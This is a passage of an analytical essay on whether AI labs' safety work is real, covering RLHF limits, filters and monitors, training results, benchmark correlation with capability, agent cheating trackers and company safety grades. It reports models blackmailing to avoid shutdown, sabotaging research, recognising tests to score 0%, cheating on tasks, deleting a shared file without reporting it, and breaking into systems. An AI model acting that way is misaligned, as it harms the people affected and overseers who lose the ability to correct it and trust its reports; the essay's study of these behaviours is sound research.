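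"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" separates problems that better practice could fix, such as careless or unrepresentative raters, from "fundamental" ones that need another method or extra safeguards. It counts people's inability to judge difficult work as fundamental. This inability matters little for the landlord question, where any adult can judge the answer, but a great deal for a system that writes software nobody fully understands. Existential-risk critics mostly worry about systems of that kind.

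Christiano had accepted much of this from the start, and the weakness of human judgement was one reason he wanted to move beyond basic RLHF. He disagreed about when that weakness would become fatal. In 2023 he thought that almost all the arguments for failure applied only above human level, and that nobody knew how far above. He called it an open question whether models would learn to behave well in training while pursuing other goals. He said the existing arguments could justify a probability of 50%, but not 90%.

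### What product hardening protects

Product hardening means making a released model harder to misuse and less likely to embarrass or harm anyone. Developers can use RLHF for this by rewarding refusals, but much of the work happens outside the model. Filters check requests and answers, staff look for accounts that show signs of abuse, and some companies restrict who can use their most capable systems. Anthropic has also studied confining knowledge with dangerous uses to separate modules within a model, which a developer can switch off.

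These measures mainly defend against people who misuse models, such as a fraudster who wants a thousand convincing emails or someone who wants help making a pathogen. Help with a pathogen could lead to a catastrophe even if no AI system had bad aims, so hardening can count as safety even in the narrow sense. Hardening is also difficult. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that RLHF had not made models robust to users trying to get around their restrictions. Dedicated filters have done better. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat an early Anthropic prototype, and none found a general way past it.

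Critics who worry about loss of control reply that a filter restricts what passes through a product but doesn't change the model's aims. Anthropic drew a similar distinction after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. The company blamed poor operational security and two "alignment issues", namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Without the hardening, the models behaved as the critics fear. The episode also supports hardening, because safeguards might have blocked some of the intrusions.

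Monitoring fits the critics' description less well. A monitor that catches a customer attempting fraud can also catch a model attempting to escape its test environment. Monitors would have caught such an attempt before the Hugging Face breach if anyone had been running them. Monitoring doesn't change the model's aims, but it gives people a chance to intervene. That chance may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

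Refusal training is harder to place than filters or monitors because it changes the model itself. It might instil a general reluctance to cause harm, or only a habit of refusing requests that resemble those in training. Researchers can investigate this by testing the model in situations its training didn't cover.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a known failure in Anthropic's own models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The safety data used to train the Claude 4 models consisted overwhelmingly of ordinary RLHF on chats and included no examples of a model using software tools. The researchers concluded that this training had been enough for chatbots but was not enough once models began to act as agents, because good behaviour in conversation had not carried over.

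They tried to close the gap by further training Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Model resists temptations like those in the tests | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
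| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Model advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Showing the model the right behaviour in near-copies of the test helped surprisingly little. Choosing examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF gave even worse results. The researchers think this preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations, which is the weakness Casper and colleagues would have predicted.

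Training directly on cases like those in the test could push the test score close to zero, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Their finding supports the critics' case, since a lab that trains this way and then reports a good score on its own test has shown very little about safety.

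The advice data supports the labs' side of the argument. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, so they look quite unlike the tests. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Most of the benefit came from one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act. Without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. These results make it hard to argue that training on behaviour can never be safety work.

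Most of these experiments used supervised training on written examples rather than RLHF, though the researchers report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They worked mainly with small and mid-sized models. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they describe aligning superintelligent AI as "still an unsolved problem".

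Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a good score can mislead. It is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like cases. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 also scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly suppressed the internal signal for this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. If Anthropic had published only the 0%, it could have misled the public without making a false statement. To the company's credit, its own researchers found the flaw.

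Better evidence that fixes can generalize came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general ability. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents outperformed 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

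This is real progress on failures that people already know how to measure, which is why Chen and colleagues chose them. They contrast these with problems where flawed human judgement would let errors through, which is where Casper and colleagues expected RLHF to fail. The list is also broad, as Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) includes violating people's privacy among its ten "alignment failures", which most existential-risk critics would classify as a product safety problem.

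Lindsey was less encouraging, writing on 3 December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a post about a team's priorities, so it deserves less weight than a controlled experiment, but an Anthropic researcher has little reason to exaggerate the point. It supports the critics' view that labs can't rely on such training, though "often" allows for exceptions such as the success of the advice data.

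People who take existential risk seriously disagree about how well the training has worked so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Christiano was harsher in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return to run the Alignment Research Center. He wrote that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent", and he fears that penalising bad behaviour produces models that still pursue reward and try harder to avoid the penalty.

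Even so, Christiano put only a 20–30% chance on existing methods breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He believed developers could push these methods much harder than they do, and thought it fairly likely that the methods could work in principle but that an AI takeover would happen anyway because developers had not applied them well enough. One commenter objected that the methods amount to little more than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that models from different labs had caused security incidents at similar rates despite very different investments in alignment. Christiano replied that he counts adjusting the reinforcement-learning environments as an existing method, and that he was sure he was more optimistic than the commenter that such changes would help.

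## What benchmark scores and company grades show

Labs often report their models' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, to demonstrate progress on safety. A higher score is hard to interpret, because a model may do better on a "safety" test just because it is more capable. In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, proposed checking for differential safety progress, meaning gains in safety beyond those that greater capability brings. They used the word "safetywashing" much as Scholl had.

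### Measuring ability first

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They rescaled every test to the same average and spread so that none would dominate, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others, so one number could summarise most of the difference between them. On this "capabilities score", Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56.

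The team then ranked the same models on a safety benchmark and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Only the last two have swapped places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the safety ranks are 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 instead, the squared differences add up to 14 and ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The first benchmark adds little to what the capabilities score already told us. The second measures something else, though with so few models it could also be measuring noise.

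Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages and treat anything below 40% as low, a cutoff they chose themselves. For comparison, they report that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and that the general-ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average.

### Which tests tracked capability

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
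|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes common in the US | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal decisions on loans, transplants and so on | 33.2% |
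| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

Every benchmark is scored so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation with capability means that more capable models did worse. Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability.

The three main bias tests fell below the line, while the tests that researchers used for alignment and "scalable oversight" (supervising models more able than their supervisors) were far above it. This is awkward for anyone who regards bias research as a decoy and alignment as the real safety work. People prefer intelligent answers, so an alignment test based on their preferences partly measures intelligence. GPQA was created in the hope that it would support experiments on oversight, but a model's own score on it measures how well the model answers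 science questions.

The Center for AI Safety organised a well-known 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from imagined catastrophes back to research problems, is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine-learning safety. They also criticise tests from their own side. Basart and Hendrycks, the Center's director, helped create ETHICS, which has one of the highest correlations in the table.

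Product hardening also did better than its critics might expect. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, the correlations with capability ranged from −28% to −43%. Scaling up a model in 2024 did not make it harder to jailbreak, so a developer who made a model more resistant had achieved something that capability alone would not have.

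One bias test failed because its scores correlated with capabilities, and this led to the paper's most direct accusation against a lab. The test, BBQ, asks questions that invite stereotyping. In the ambiguous version, a short story mentions two people without saying which of them did something, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version supplies the missing fact, so the question tests reading comprehension, and its capabilities correlation is 76.8%. BBQ's creators included this version only for comparison with the ambiguous one, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric.

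That is one named developer and one benchmark. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, takes "Safetywashing" as its closest model and credits it with auditing the gap between safety claims and the evidence for them. This is a bit generous, because "Safetywashing" measures how many benchmarks would let a lab pass off capability as safety, but not how often labs do it. It also suggests motives for doing so, such as public relations and grant money.

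### What the correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good. Ranking models alphabetically would probably produce a low correlation too. A low correlation also doesn't show that the harm being measured is important. Even if CrowS-Pairs measured stereotyping perfectly, its scores wouldn't show how much stereotyping matters compared with fraud or bioweapons.

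The strongly negative correlations need particular care. WMDP scores fall as capability rises, about as consistently as ETHICS scores increase, so a model can score well on WMDP because it knows little. Ren and colleagues consider this a strength of the test, since a lab can't raise its score just by building a bigger model. That is a fair point, but a lab could still raise its score by releasing a less capable model.

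A high correlation has limits too, as the paper's discussion of calibration shows. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the model's calibration error to a second term, which for right-or-wrong answers is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence has zero calibration error but a Brier score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model scores better even though both are equally well calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for calibration error alone.

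The Brier score is therefore a bad way to compare one company's model with another's. But if researchers try two calibration methods on the same model and leave its accuracy unchanged, the score can show which method worked. Similarly, an oversight experiment might test whether a weak judge reaches more correct answers with a strong model's help, and GPQA's correlation across 26 models doesn't show whether that method succeeds. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but object that this norm has been weak in practice. They cite image-recognition research, where early measures controlled for capability but later work drifted away from them.

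They also draw a practical conclusion that seems to me to be stronger for some properties than for others.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" argues that if a safety property improves as models grow, researchers should leave it to scaling and work on problems that will persist. The tendency to repeat common misconceptions is a good candidate to leave to scaling, and the paper's TruthfulQA result is a reason to discount OpenAI's 2023 claim about GPT-4's accuracy as evidence of safety work. Leaving a property to scaling is riskier when it improves only while people can still check the models' answers.

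### Newer models and other tests

All 26 models date from 2024 or earlier. The closest thing to a rerun is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026), which tested up to 22 models from 2024–25 on four safety benchmarks for agents and later widened part of the study to 41 models. It measured capability with only two exams, one of which was GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a safety benchmark.

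The link between capability and safety was weak or unstable. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. On 40 models the correlation weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too wide to tell whether it had really changed. Small samples gave the researchers misleading results more than once, including a correlation of 0.85 on their first nine models that fell to 0.16 on twenty.

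Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar exam scores differed considerably in safety depending on which company made them. This supports labs that say their safety work has an effect, because capability alone would not produce such differences. It doesn't prove them right, since each company contributed only a few models and exams may miss the abilities that matter for agents.

They found flaws when they looked more closely at individual benchmarks. In one, models judge whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe, and a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score. Another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm but fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the top score among the 18 models compared, and it was one of the weakest on the science exam.

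### What a pass rate hides

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. It defines AI safety about as broadly as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do, so its sample covers topics from bias to weapons.

They found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Just two of the 210 look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. They also found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

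Pass rates are a particular problem when "safety" covers both rudeness and mass death. A model that fails one test in a hundred scores 99% whether the failure is an offensive joke or a usable recipe for a pathogen. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by how often people make such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, which looks like a small difference. With frequency included, they estimate about one failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate. This improves on a raw refusal rate, but a rare request can still lead to the worst outcome, so they also want benchmarks to measure severity.

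Outside companies that test models also use "safety" loosely. Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with *Toward a safer future* (2026), which cites recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently and with harmful side effects. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, so a model could top it and still behave like the agents in those incidents. Artificial Analysis calls the index a first step and explains plainly what it measures, so readers who look past the title need not be misled.

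### Agents that cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on the same day, comes closer to testing for that behaviour. Gray Swan keeps the tracker's 17 benchmarks private so that they stay out of training data. It also separates "catastrophic risks", including biological weapons and loss of control, from "general risks", including bias and data protection. This avoids much of the confusion over the word "safety".

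Its loss-of-control category measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

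GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, gives Gray Swan's figures for other models: 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gaps this large are unlikely to be noise, and they matter to anyone choosing an agent. They may also bear on catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to an evaluation, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. Cawley (2026) draws the same inference in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The inference is plausible, but the tracker's test covers only low-stakes cheating.

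The gaps in cheating rates are weaker evidence of differential safety progress. According to Faisal, the seven lowest rates are all from models by OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. An agent that can do a task properly has less need to cheat, so part of their lead may come from ability. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon also differ in capability, as well as in what Google did about cheating. The tenfold gap between Neon and Astra is stronger evidence because both are recent flagship models, but two models are too few to settle the question. Comparing cheating rates among equally capable models, or in one model before and after a change in its training, would give better evidence.

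A reported cheating rate can also be low because some cheating went undetected. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and warns that its results are lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading 0% for misalignment suggests.

### Grading the companies

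Benchmarks test models, but the accusation that a lab makes only a token effort on safety is about the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read files on each company and gave letter grades in the areas they knew. They could weight the indicators within an area as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas for an overall grade.

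| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The three leading labs all scored lower on existential safety than on current harms, as the critics would predict. Reviewers found that they had "no explicit safety strategy" for existential risk, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". This weakness is hard to see in Anthropic's overall C+, because existential safety makes up only a sixth of the grade and the company earned a B+ for sharing information.

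However, the two columns don't measure effort on the same scale. The grade for current harms draws on benchmark results, privacy, past incidents and military work. The grade for existential safety depends on whether a company has a credible plan to control systems that nobody has built, and a company could spend heavily on that problem and still have no plan. The difference between the grades is therefore better evidence that labs are unprepared for catastrophe than that they aren't trying.

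The grades also don't suggest that labs have dealt with present harms. Reviewers cited lawsuits over suicides and reports that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of minors. One reviewer said this part of the grading was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the Future of Life Institute agrees that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the damage. Another thought the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably came from alignment working "too well", with models flattering users or obeying malicious ones. A third complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" that was out of touch with real risks, including death. The institute links companies' narrow definitions of danger to "safety-washing".

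The institute campaigns on AI policy, so it isn't a neutral examiner. It exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it published the 2023 call for a six-month pause. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A panel did the grading, but the institute chose the panel and the indicators. The institute also relies mainly on what companies publish and can't verify their claims, so a secretive company with good practices could get a worse grade than an open one with mediocre practices.

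The index's most useful evidence of token effort is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. In some cases, a pause now depends on what competitors do. This evidence doesn't depend on the grades, and anyone can check it by comparing successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks.
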